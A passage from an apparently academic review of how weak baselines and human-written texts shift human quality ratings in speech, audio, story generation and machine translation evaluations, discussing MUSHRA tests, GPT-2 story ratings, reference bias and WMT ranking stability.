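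The first cut is the most relevant to the effect of a single very weak baseline, because it removed the worst systems, and one of the remaining systems then lost 1.05 points. But it removed 94 systems, half of the test, rather than one. The table also gives the *largest* drop in each test, and most systems lost less. Some scores would have fallen anyway, because Cooper and Yamagishi kept the systems with high original scores, and a few of those had presumably scored too high by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a whole point, though, because an average of 304 ratings has a standard error of only about 0.06 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.

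A change of listeners is harder to rule out. The new listeners were all native speakers of English, and the original ones may have been easier to please if they had a different background. Comparisons among the four new tests avoid this problem, but the results are less clear. The 2011 system that came last in the 11-system test had also come last among the synthetic voices in the 23-system test, yet it scored another 0.39 points lower in the smaller test. The removal of a worse voice can't explain that drop. Perhaps Cooper and Yamagishi raised the average quality by removing the other 12 systems, which would lower the score according to adaptation-level theory, or perhaps the 24 listeners in the last test were harsh.

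### Old voices beside new ones

Adding strong systems should have much the same effect as removing weak ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) revisited the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a yearly speech synthesis contest. They picked the best example of each older technology and had listeners rate these alongside four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than in 2013.

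According to Cooper and Yamagishi's summary of this work, the three older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. In this case, the presence of better systems pushed the weaker systems' scores closer together at the lower end of the scale, much as the presence of worse systems pushes the better systems' scores closer together at the upper end.

The full-point drop can't be attributed to the newer systems alone. Le Maguer and colleagues also left out the weaker 2013 entries by choosing only the best of each older technology, and either change could have lowered the scores. People had also grown used to better synthetic voices on their phones over those nine years, so a listener in 2022 might have given an old voice a 2 even with nothing else to compare it with. The same researchers later ran four more experiments on this question. *Innovative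 Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from ADAPT, the Irish research centre behind the work, reports that mean opinion scores were sensitive to the presence of both lower- and higher-quality systems, but doesn't give the size of either effect.

Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that the same thing may have happened by accident to the published scores of Tacotron 2, a neural text-to-speech system. Its makers reported a mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018, and other researchers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Tacotron 2 had not become worse, but researchers were comparing it with better systems. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that the three scores can't be compared directly, because the tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data and even the steps on the rating scale. The 1.52-point decline illustrates what range-equalizing bias could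 do, but it doesn't measure the size of that bias.

The 2023 Blizzard Challenge included 18 teams' systems, a human voice and two baselines, one of which was a version of Tacotron 2 that worked from spelling. Both baselines scored very low, far behind the other systems. One of the competing teams writes in *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) that this "somewhat compresses the scale for the best models", and that a second test therefore covered only the best three or four. People who evaluate text worry about much the same situation. The team doesn't estimate the compression, and no test without the baselines exists to measure it against. But the remark matches Cooper and Yamagishi's finding, under controlled conditions, that a wide range of quality hides differences between good systems.

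### Speech and audio tests with a fixed low point

Researchers who run listening tests have long known about these shifts, and one remedy they use is to deliberately include a very weak baseline in every test. In a *MUSHRA* test (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), listeners score several versions of the same recording from 0 to 100 and can play the clean original at any time. The versions they score include an unlabelled copy of the original and one or more listening-test anchors (the weak baselines). Researchers hope that using the same best and worst items in every test will make the scores in between comparable across tests.

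*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) reports two runs of a listening test in which crowdworkers rated four codecs, programs that compress speech so that it takes up less data, on 100 recordings. The listening-test anchor was speech from an older codec, Opus, at 6 kilobits per second in the first run and at 9, which sounds better, in the second. The four codecs scored higher with the worse anchor, and the gaps between three of them were smaller.

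This evidence comes closest to a direct answer, because the codecs, the clean original and the recordings all stayed the same. Part of the work used a new format in which listeners rate one codec at a time against the listening-test anchor and the original, and Lechler and Balić then rescaled those scores to match the ends of the ordinary MUSHRA test. Rescaling alone could shift the scores. But the ordinary test's scores, which needed no rescaling, closely matched the rescaled ones under the better anchor, so the drop doesn't seem to be an artefact of the rescaling.

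Two results don't fit this pattern. The best two codecs became harder to tell apart with the better listening-test anchor, which Lechler and Balić attribute to the contrast with the very clean original. Also, when listeners rated the codecs one at a time, one called Stablecodec scored below another, ESC, with the worse anchor but above it with the better one. The same result appeared in a plain five-point test, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

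Schinkel-Bielefeld and a co-author found that when the quality of a listening-test anchor changes, listeners shift their scale by up to 60% of the change. If an organiser replaced an anchor that deserves a 30 with one that deserves a 20, the scores of other items near it would therefore rise by at most 6 points. They would rise by 10 points if listeners always gave the worst item the same score, and not at all if listeners had a fixed idea of quality. The researchers expected expert listeners to resist the change, because experts give very consistent scores when they repeat a test, but even a 5-point difference between anchors made results hard to compare.

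Keeping the listening-test anchors constant doesn't solve the problem either. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, took 20 seconds of a jazz-rock recording and made duller versions by filtering out more and more of the high frequencies. Each listener scored 11 versions. Six were the same for everyone: the original, two anchors (one poor, one middling) and three others. The remaining five were all better than the middling anchor for half of the listeners and all worse for the other half.

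The two groups gave nearly the same scores to the best and worst versions, but their scores for those in the middle differed. Listeners who had heard mostly poor versions scored the listening test's mid-quality anchor 27.3 points higher, out of 100, than listeners who had heard mostly good ones. Both groups heard the same anchor and the same best and worst versions, so only the anchor's rank had changed. Seven of the ten other versions ranked below it in the mostly poor set, compared with two in the mostly good set. Range-frequency theory, with range and rank weighted equally as in the earlier worked example, predicts a difference of 25 points.

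Zieliński's 120 listeners (99 after screening) had never taken part in a listening test, and practised listeners might be less biased. Scores in the middle of the scale shifted even though the scale had verbal labels from "bad" to "excellent" and Zieliński told listeners to score according to them. Balyka and Zielinski later compared labelled and unlabelled scales with another group of more than 120 inexperienced listeners, and found that a lopsided mix of quality distorted the scale more than the labels did. Listeners who saw one slider at a time showed the same bias, which counts against Zieliński's suspicion that it came from people liking to spread out a row of sliders on a screen. An earlier experiment by Zieliński and colleagues, from 2007, found shifts of up to 22% of the scale.

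Listeners' knowledge about the weak item can also affect its own score. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study based on an open collection of audio-quality ratings, one group of listeners gave filtered recordings much lower scores when they served as listening-test anchors than when they appeared among other filtered recordings. The researchers attribute this to the training, which had explicitly mentioned "anchors". They think these listeners, who were good at spotting defects but new to the MUSHRA test format, marked down whatever they took to be an anchor. People who rate text might do the same if they can guess which output is the baseline. A large gap between a baseline and the other systems would then partly reflect the raters' expectations.

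### When the effect should be large or small

In all of these speech and audio experiments, items in the middle or lower part of the test score higher when the other items are worse, but the size of the difference varies widely. Lechler and Balić found that a codec's average differed by at most 3.38 points out of 100 in one comparison and 0.53 in another, depending on whether listeners rated it alone, against the listening-test anchor and the original, or together with rival codecs. Zieliński found a difference of 27.3 points when the lowest and highest quality in the test stayed the same but the other items changed.

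The most likely reason is the mix of items in each test. The rival codecs were few and some were close in quality, so the items weren't concentrated at one end of the quality range. Zieliński deliberately put nearly half of the items on one side. (Rescaling the codec scores to make the two ends match also produced some of the agreement.) A text evaluation with one trigram model among six systems therefore shouldn't show the shift that many poor items cause. An evaluation that compares one new system with an old model, two ablated versions and a trigram model might, because four of its five systems could be worse than the new one.

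One bad system can still have a large effect if it extends the range of quality. A MUSHRA listening test already includes a low-quality anchor, so a second item of about the same quality adds little except one more place in the rank order. Most text evaluations have no fixed low point. If the worst story in the set is dull but readable, some raters will give it a 1. If gibberish is added, they will give the gibberish the 1 and the dull story a higher score, unless the instructions or their own standards had already reserved the 1 for gibberish.

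A system near the top of the scale has less to gain from a very weak baseline than a middling system does. The scores of the best recordings in Cooper and Yamagishi's tests hardly changed when the weak systems were removed, and the clean original in a MUSHRA test stays near 100 whatever else is in the set. But if an evaluation has no human reference or other excellent text, raters may give its best system a 5 that it would not get alongside better texts.

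The effect of making the baseline worse is the least clear. In a listening test, replacing a poor anchor with a poorer one raised the codecs' scores, but both anchors were recognisable versions of the speech that listeners were judging. Raters may dismiss a story from a trigram model instead of comparing the other stories with it. An experiment with three groups of raters could settle this for stories. One group would see only the systems of interest, the second would also see a poor but readable system, and the third would see the systems of interest alongside gibberish.

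## What changes when raters also see human-written text?

A well-written human text gives raters a high point of comparison, whereas near-gibberish gives them a low one. In the range-frequency example above, adding an excellent human text lowered the scores of the middle and best systems. When researchers tested this on real ratings of generated stories, the machine's scores also fell, though only slightly for grammar.

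### GPT-2 stories with and without a human story

Karpinska and colleagues took 200 prompts that Reddit users had answered with short stories. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on other stories from the same collection and had it write stories for the 200 prompts. All the stories, human and machine, were at most 150 words long. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The scale had labels only at its two ends.

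One group of workers saw only GPT-2 stories, one at a time. Three other groups, on three different days, saw only human-written stories. A fifth group saw the GPT-2 story and the human-written story for the same prompt together and scored both. No worker belonged to more than one group, and nobody told the workers who wrote each story.

| Criterion | Human stories alone (range over three days) | GPT-2 stories alone | Human stories beside GPT-2 | GPT-2 stories beside human |
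|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Relevance | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 |

When workers saw only GPT-2 stories or only human-written ones, GPT-2's ratings came close to the human writers'. Averaged over the three days, the human lead was 0.19 points for relevance and 0.09 for likability. When workers saw both kinds side by side, the lead grew to 0.79 and 0.49. The lead for coherence roughly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.44. Human and GPT-2 stories received nearly the same grammar ratings in both setups.

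Karpinska and colleagues conclude that workers can't reliably tell GPT-2's stories from human-written ones unless they see both. That is slightly too strong, because the human stories scored significantly higher on coherence and relevance on the first day, relevance and likability on the second, and coherence alone on the third. But the differences varied by day, so a researcher who collected the human ratings on the second day would have reported that GPT-2's stories were less likable, while one who collected them on the third would have found no significant difference in likability. The tests also treat all 600 or so ratings of each kind of story as independent, but a few busy workers supplied most of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

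Depending on which workers rated the stories, GPT-2 could even score higher than the human writers. Workers from countries where English isn't the main language gave the same human stories 3.45 for coherence, significantly lower than the 3.82 that workers in English-speaking countries gave GPT-2.

### Was it the human story that lowered the scores?

The fifth group may have rated more harshly. It gave the human stories 3.83 for coherence, lower than on any of the three earlier days and about 0.2 points below their average. If stricter workers caused that gap, their strictness would explain nearly half of GPT-2's 0.43-point drop in coherence. It would explain much less of the 0.74-point drop in relevance, since the human stories' relevance score stayed within its usual range. GPT-2's likability fell by 0.43 points, only slightly more than the 0.36 points by which the human stories' likability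 varied between days.

The rating gap between the two stories in the fifth group is better evidence than the drop between groups, because the same people rated both stories.

A contrast effect should also have raised the human stories' scores, since workers now saw them alongside worse stories. Their scores didn't go above the earlier range on any criterion. The workers may have been stricter, which could have hidden a rise, or the human stories may have been about as good as workers expected a story to be, so that seeing a bad one alongside made no difference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

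The study also can't separate the effect of human writing from the effect of seeing two stories for one prompt, because it has no control group that sees two GPT-2 stories side by side. If relevance scores fell in that group too, the layout would explain part of the drop, perhaps because it makes people check each story against the prompt.

Karpinska and colleagues suspect that raters become more generous after repeatedly seeing incoherent text. Most workers rated only one or two stories, so they had little time to change. But the few who rated the most stories could have become more generous and raised the averages. Comparing their early ratings with their late ones would be an easy way to test this.

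Relevance ratings changed most. The evaluability hypothesis would explain this, since readers may not realise how closely a story could have followed its prompt until they see one that does. But the three English teachers who later rated the same stories found relevance the easiest thing to judge in GPT-2's stories, even though they judged each story alone, which makes this explanation less convincing. Inattention may be a simpler one. Across the crowdsourcing experiments, an average of 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task. Workers also spent less time on GPT-2's stories than on human ones (92 seconds against 135, on average), whereas the teachers spent more (87 against 70). Someone who skims a story about dentists may miss that it changes subject halfway through, but will probably notice if the story next to it stays on topic.

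The steady grammar scores don't help distinguish between these explanations. The teachers gave GPT-2 4.56 for grammar and the human writers 4.50, so there was almost no difference for them to notice when they saw the texts side by side.

Karpinska and colleagues say that the human stories helped workers calibrate their ratings. That holds for the average ratings but not for the ratings of individual stories. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For GPT-2's stories, alpha fell from 0.05 to 0.04 for coherence and from 0.10 to 0.06 for relevance when workers saw them beside human stories instead of alone. The fifth group's ratings show that GPT-2 wrote worse stories on average, but they are little help in identifying which of its stories were bad. In the chatbot study by Santhanam and colleagues, agreement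 mostly rose when workers saw a human reply, but they saw a score with that reply.

### Readers who had already seen human stories

The teachers rated all 200 human stories and then, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories. They didn't know that a machine had written the second set. They gave the human stories 4.38 for coherence, 3.82 for relevance and 3.69 for likability, and GPT-2's stories 3.73, 2.54 and 2.96. (The text of the paper compares these last three figures with crowd scores of 4.11, 3.71 and 3.37, but according to its own results table those are first-day scores for human stories.)

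For relevance and likability, the teachers' scores for GPT-2 are close to the 2.70 and 2.99 the crowd gave it beside a human story. For coherence, they are closer to the crowd's score for GPT-2 alone, so the side-by-side scores can't simply be treated as the accurate ones. The gap between human and GPT-2 scores is a better guide, and on all three criteria the teachers' gap was closer to the crowd's side-by-side gap.

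These teachers had already read 200 human stories when they rated GPT-2's, so their ratings don't show that experts can do without a human text for comparison. The workers who rated GPT-2 alone had seen no human stories in the task. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, that they had to readjust it for the second set, and that seeing both kinds together would have made this easier. Three more teachers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, also rated the human stories first and scored them higher for coherence (4.55, against 3.99 for GPT-2's). Karpinska and colleagues would have needed teachers who read only GPT-2's stories to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having read human stories.

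Showing people human examples in advance doesn't always help them recognize machine-generated text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked non-experts whether a person or a machine had written various stories, news articles and recipes. When the machine was GPT-3, people did no better than guessing. The researchers then tried training people briefly with detailed instructions, annotated examples, or pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy reached 55% at best, and didn't improve significantly across the three kinds of text. Raters who can't identify machine text could still judge quality well. But if they can't find a consistent difference between human and machine text when they look for one, seeing a human example is unlikely to raise their standards much.

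The GPT-2 result dates from when human text was nearly always better. By 2023, GPT-3 scored only 0.15 points below human writers for coherence in the story study by Xie and colleagues.

### Translations that raters compare with a reference

In translation evaluation, raters have often used a human translation to judge what the output should mean. This lets people who can't read the source language take part, but it risks *reference bias*, in which a correct translation loses points for being worded differently from the human one. Listeners in MUSHRA audio tests similarly compare recordings with the single clean original, but a human translation is only one of many good translations.

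Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each with four professional human translations. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, rated how much of the human translation's meaning each output expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Every group rated the same 100 outputs but compared them with a different set of human translations. The groups' average ratings were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

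One output read "But all this is beyond the control of you." The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" scored it 3.4. The other groups, whose references expressed the idea in different words, scored it 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8.

Raters who shared a reference also agreed slightly more. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, averaged 0.197 for pairs with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different references. It averaged 0.190 among five people who worked from the Chinese original. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters, and recommended comparing translations with the original text instead.

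The sentences were chosen because their outputs resembled some references much more than others, so an ordinary test set should show a smaller effect. The average ratings also don't fit very well with the explanation that raters mainly reward wording similar to the reference. The reference set that gave the lowest average, 1.98, was the second closest to the outputs in wording, according to BLEU (an automatic measure of word overlap), and the set that gave the highest was the furthest away. If the explanation were right, the order should have been more like the reverse.

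### The dispute over reference bias

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, examined the original data and code and found several mistakes in the confidence intervals for the agreement figures. The intervals were too narrow, partly because the code drew its random samples incorrectly. The corrected intervals overlapped, so the data no longer showed that sharing a reference improves agreement.

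Ma and colleagues also pointed out that the average scores of people with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages. They thought the differences between groups might be due only to differences between individual raters.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an average over five people should vary less than one person's scores. Within the four groups, the gap between the most generous and the strictest person was 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97 points. If people vary that much and references make no difference, then by a rough calculation the four group averages would typically span about 0.3 points, but they spanned more than twice that. Something probably differed between the groups, though it needn't have been a preference for familiar wording. Some references may have been vaguer, or harder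 to match in full.

Ma and colleagues then ran an experiment with the same 100 outputs and another 70 translated from English into Spanish. Professional translators corrected each output while looking only at the original text. Crowdworkers scored every output twice, in separate runs, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. A corrected version keeps whatever was already right, so harmless differences in wording shouldn't lower the score. If reference bias were strong, many outputs would score well against the correction and badly against the reference.

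Very few did. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, which is known to favour similar wording, correlated with the scores against the corrections at only 0.399 and 0.588. Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of reference bias. (*REBEAL* cites their paper as if it had confirmed the bias.)

This experiment is the better test of whether individual translations get unfair scores, since at least 15 people rated each output. But it couldn't have detected the shift that Fomicheva and Specia reported in the group averages, because Ma and colleagues standardised each person's scores, which removes any rise or fall common to all of that person's scores. If a reference made raters half a point stricter with every translation, the correlation wouldn't change.

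Research on whole systems is consistent with Ma and colleagues' result. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) had professional translators rate English–German systems in both a source-based and a target-based assessment, and the two correlated at 0.90. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so some systems could change rank between the two assessments.

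Reference bias may matter most when raters judge a human translation against machine translations. At WMT 2019, raters of German-to-English translations compared each one with a human reference, so the organisers needed a second human translation to compare with the machines' output. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that raters may have marked this second translation down for differing from the first. If so, some of the machines' apparent success came from rating translations against that reference.

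### Seeing a human text and knowing that it is human

The workers and teachers in the GPT-2 experiment saw no labels showing whether a person or a machine wrote each story, so only the stories or the layout could have changed their scores. In the translation experiments, Fomicheva and Specia mentioned "the human translation" in their question, so their raters knew which text was the standard. Ma and colleagues asked whether the black text adequately expressed the meaning of the grey text, without mentioning people or machines.

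This could be one reason the results differ, if people defer more to wording they know to be human. But the number of raters, the scale and the use of standardised scores also differed.

A label could also change how people read the machine's text. The teachers found coherence hardest to rate in GPT-2's stories because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant by odd passages. A teacher who knew that the author was a language model might give up sooner and score the story lower, even without a human story to compare it with. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by showing the same pairs of texts to three groups, one with correct labels, one with no labels, and one with the labels swapped. Since the texts would be identical, any difference between the groups would come from the labels.

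### Raters who don't rank the human text first

A human text can set a high standard only if raters think it is good. Freitag, Foster and colleagues, in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), had different kinds of raters score translations from WMT 2020. The ten English-to-German entries included three human translations. WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked these first, fourth and last by standardised score. Professional translators, using a scale from 0 to 6, ranked them in the top three places, with scores of 5.16, 4.90 and 4.32. The best machine system scored 3.95.

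The human translation that WMT's raters ranked last was unusual, because linguists had made it by rewording an existing translation as thoroughly as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Crowdworkers using a 0-to-6 scale ranked it fifth, and they scored the entries much closer together than professionals using the same scale did. The crowdworkers' averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

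For Chinese to English, WMT's crowdworkers compared the translations with a human reference and ranked the competing human translation last of nine. This looks like the reference bias suspected in the 2019 results. But reference bias can't be the whole reason, because crowdworkers who worked from the Chinese and used the 0-to-6 scale also ranked it only seventh of ten. The rank itself means little, since their average scores were all within 0.28 points of each other. Professionals ranked both human translations highest.

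The same human translation can therefore affect a professional's and a crowdworker's ratings differently, even within the same batch. To the professional it is clearly the best text there, so range-frequency theory predicts lower scores for the machine translations, whereas the crowdworker may consider it just another decent translation.

### When machines match or beat the human text

Since then, human translations have lost first place even with professional raters. *REBEAL* tracked their rankings in the WMT campaigns where professionals mark and classify errors. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, human translations ranked first for none of the three pairs. One ranked second of 15, another eighth of 15, and the two for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

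*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend across more languages. Of the 15 language pairs with a human translation, only six had it in the top group, which contains the systems that significance tests couldn't clearly separate from the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, matched or beat the human translation for ten pairs. The results for six pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how much the human translation's position varied.

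| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine | Human rank by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1st |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1st |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6th |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9th |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 10th |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11th |

Some of these ranks are uncertain. One person gave all the Czech-to-German scores. WMT's translators are professionals, but their work isn't edited as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn translation would be. Kocmi and colleagues add that the raters' taste in style may have affected the results. Rating translations by marking their errors may also favour machines. Literary texts got the highest scores of any domain, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

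The trend isn't uniform either. In the 2026 ratings that *In the Blind* reanalyses, human translation from scratch came first of 44 systems. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's output, came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. Human translations covered only some of the language pairs, so these overall ranks compare averages over different texts. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model used as a judge ranked the same two kinds of human work in the opposite order, with an average rank of 1.3 for post-editing and 13.3 for translation from scratch.

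Adding a human text lowered GPT-2's scores, but it may not lower another system's. In the range-frequency example, where the three systems have qualities of 60, 70 and 80, a human text with a quality of 75 would lower the middle score from 3 to 2.7 and leave the other two unchanged. A human text with a quality of 50 would raise the lower two scores, as a machine baseline of that quality did. The human translation could well have made the machines look worse for English to Icelandic, but it probably had little effect for English to Russian, where several machines were better than it and several were worse. Nobody seems to have checked this by collecting the same ratings without the human translation.

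A mediocre human text can distort ratings more when raters use it as a reference than when it is one of the texts being rated. If raters judge how much of the reference's meaning an output expresses, an output that is more accurate than the reference gets no credit for that accuracy and may lose points for the difference. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, two outputs scored well against their corrected versions but badly against the ordinary reference. For one of them, the reference contained a mistake. For the other, the output and the reference used defensible translations of "a straightforward man" that differ in meaning, *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man) in the output and *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man) in the reference.

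Ma and colleagues treated these cases as isolated and expected reference mistakes to be rare. *REBEAL* has since counted such mistakes in the WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024. Professionals marked at least one error, often a minor one, in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair.

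## Can the choice of baselines change which system comes out ahead?

A baseline that shifts every system's score equally leaves their order alone. The order should also survive an uneven effect, provided that raters see all the systems alongside the same texts. In the range-frequency example, the system at 80 always beat the one at 70, which always beat the one at 60, whichever extra texts raters saw. (A shared baseline could still change the order by making raters notice a different quality, as the dictionary with 20,000 entries did in Hsee's experiment.)

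The ranking can reverse when raters see the systems alongside different texts. In the same example, the system at 60 scored 3.1 in the set with the very weak baseline, and the system at 70 scored 2.2 in the set with the human text. If raters saw each system only in that set, the worse one would come out 0.9 points ahead.

Most of the evidence on this comes from WMT, which publishes its raters' individual judgments.

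### Unequal opponents

In 2010, WMT's raters saw a source sentence, a human reference and five translations, and ranked the translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each translation was compared with the four others, and a system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. The organisers drew the five translations at random from all the entries. To catch careless raters, they also entered the human reference as if it were another system, and it won or tied about 96% of its comparisons.

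Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that a system could lose more often just because it was compared with the reference more often, and could gain from being compared with a poor competitor. They tested the first effect by correlating how often each system was compared with the reference with the system's score. Over all eight language pairs the correlation was close to zero, at −0.107. It was −0.433 for English to German, as they expected, but +0.341 for Spanish to English, where systems compared with the reference more often did slightly better.

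The effect can't have been large. For English to German, the reference appeared in roughly 19% to 26% of a system's rankings, as one of four opponents, so it accounted for about 5% to 6.5% of the system's comparisons. If a system won or tied 60% of its other comparisons and almost none against the reference, going from 5% to 6.5% would lower its score by about one percentage point, while the systems' scores were spread over tens of points. With only 18 systems, a correlation of −0.433 could also well be due to chance.

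Similar competitors may have mattered more than poor ones. Because a tie counted as much as a win, systems that often tied with each other all gained. In the preliminary results for 2011, four similarly built systems scored higher than CU-TectoMT, which worked quite differently, but lower when only outright wins counted. This can happen even if every system is compared with every other equally often. Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties and dividing a system's wins by its wins plus losses.

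An example from 2010 shows how hard it is to tell why two systems change order. CU-TectoMT beat CU-Bojar in 37 of the 81 rankings that included both systems and lost in 29, but its official score was lower, at 60.1% against 65.6%. In its other rankings, CU-TectoMT may have been compared with stronger systems or on harder sentences, or 81 rankings may have been too few. Six people then compared the two systems on the 63 sentences involved. They preferred CU-Bojar 125 times and CU-TectoMT 118 times, so neither order looks reliable.

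### Why absolute scores didn't solve the problem

WMT tried out direct assessment in 2016 and made it the main method in 2017. Raters scored one translation at a time, so they no longer compared systems directly. The organisers knew that raters adjust their use of the scale to the quality they see, so they tried to give each system the same share of every 100-item batch. This was meant to make the adjustment affect all systems equally.

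To correct for harsh and lenient raters, they also converted the scores to z-scores, which count standard deviations above or below the rater's average.

*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) uses three imaginary batches of four translations to show how this correction can go wrong.

| Raw scores in the batch | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of a raw 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
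| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | 32.3 | −0.39 |

The 0 could be a deliberately damaged text and the 100 a human reference. A translation with the same raw score of 50 gets a higher z-score in a batch with the damaged text and a lower one in a batch with the reference. In the third batch, a translation needs a raw score of 75 to get the same z-score as a 50 in the second. At 70, its z-score would be 0.28, and it would rank below the translation that scored 50.

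An extreme text also increases the standard deviation, so the other differences in the batch shrink when scores are standardized. A 25-point gap equals 1.22 standard deviations in the first batch but only 0.77 in the other two.

Converting each rater's scores to z-scores corrects for differences in leniency if all the raters score the same translations, or equally good ones. Otherwise, a rater with a high average may be lenient or may have had better translations, and the conversion removes the whole difference as if it were leniency. Each translation is then scored relative to the others in the rater's batch, which is roughly what adaptation-level theory supposes raters do in their heads. This happens even if the rater's own standards never change.

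WMT's organisers included damaged texts and human reference translations when they calculated the mean and standard deviation, even when they used these texts only as quality checks and left them out of the results. A damaged text could therefore change a system's standardised score without changing the ratings that system received. This has little effect on the ranking if every batch contains about the same amount of damaged text, and nearly all batches contained some. Human translations were less evenly spread. In the 2020 evaluations of translation out of English, the share of batches that included one ranged from 8.3% for Inuktitut to 73.4% for Chinese.

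### Recalculating the rankings without some systems

Knowles took 46 WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020 that she could reproduce closely enough to analyse. Raters had scored unconnected sentences for 21 of them and sentences in order within a document for the other 25. She removed some of the systems along with their ratings, recalculated the z-scores and checked whether the remaining systems were still in the same order. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, that order should not have changed.

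She also checked the *significance clusters*. WMT draws a line under a system if it is significantly better than every system below it, and the systems between two lines form a cluster. Researchers usually treat systems in the same cluster as tied.

| Entries removed | Order changed, unconnected sentences | Order changed, documents | Clusters changed, unconnected sentences | Clusters changed, documents |
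|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Human texts | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |

Removing one system changed the order in about 70% of the rankings based on documents. These rankings cover different years and language pairs from those based on unconnected sentences, so the comparison between the two kinds isn't controlled. But the difference also appears among the 2020 Mechanical Turk rankings, where removing the human texts changed the order in all seven rankings based on documents and in one of the three based on unconnected sentences.

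Fewer ratings could make any ranking less stable, so Knowles also ran a version that kept every rating. She divided the human texts' scores by 1.25, 1.5, 2, 4 or 10, as if a mediocre or terrible system had taken their place. The document rankings again changed more often, but the others changed too, and more often as the divisor grew.

Much can depend on such a replacement, as the 2020 English-to-German ranking shows. AFRL (the US Air Force Research Laboratory) was originally ranked ahead of PROMT, a translation software company, but in the same cluster.

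| Human scores divided by | Result for AFRL and PROMT |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | AFRL ahead, same cluster |
| 1.25 or 1.5 | AFRL significantly better |
| 2 | PROMT significantly better |
| 4 or 10 | PROMT ahead, same cluster |

Raters' judgments of the two systems did not change. Knowles chose this case because it was dramatic. It is unusual in including several human translations, and it had fewer ratings than some other language pairs, at about 1,124 per system. But even first place depended on the scores given to human translations in the Chinese-to-English ranking, which had about 2,035 ratings per system. VolcTrans was originally significantly better than every other machine system. As Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations, VolcTrans dropped in the ranking, and its cluster merged with the one below.

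Nobody rated anything again for these recalculations, so they show the effect of how scores are processed but not of how raters react to different baselines. Raters who had actually seen a terrible system instead of a human translation might have scored the other systems differently. If they had raised only the middling scores, as listeners did in some speech tests, the order could have changed in ways that Knowles's method can't detect.

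The counts also make the instability look worse than it usually is, because a ranking of a dozen systems counts as changed even if only two neighbours swap places. Many of the changes were swaps between close systems, sometimes within a cluster. Knowles doesn't report how often the winner changed. Still, a swap between two good systems matters to someone who has to pick one. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) consider consistent rankings across repeated evaluations essential for decisions such as product launches.

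### Why whole documents made the order less stable

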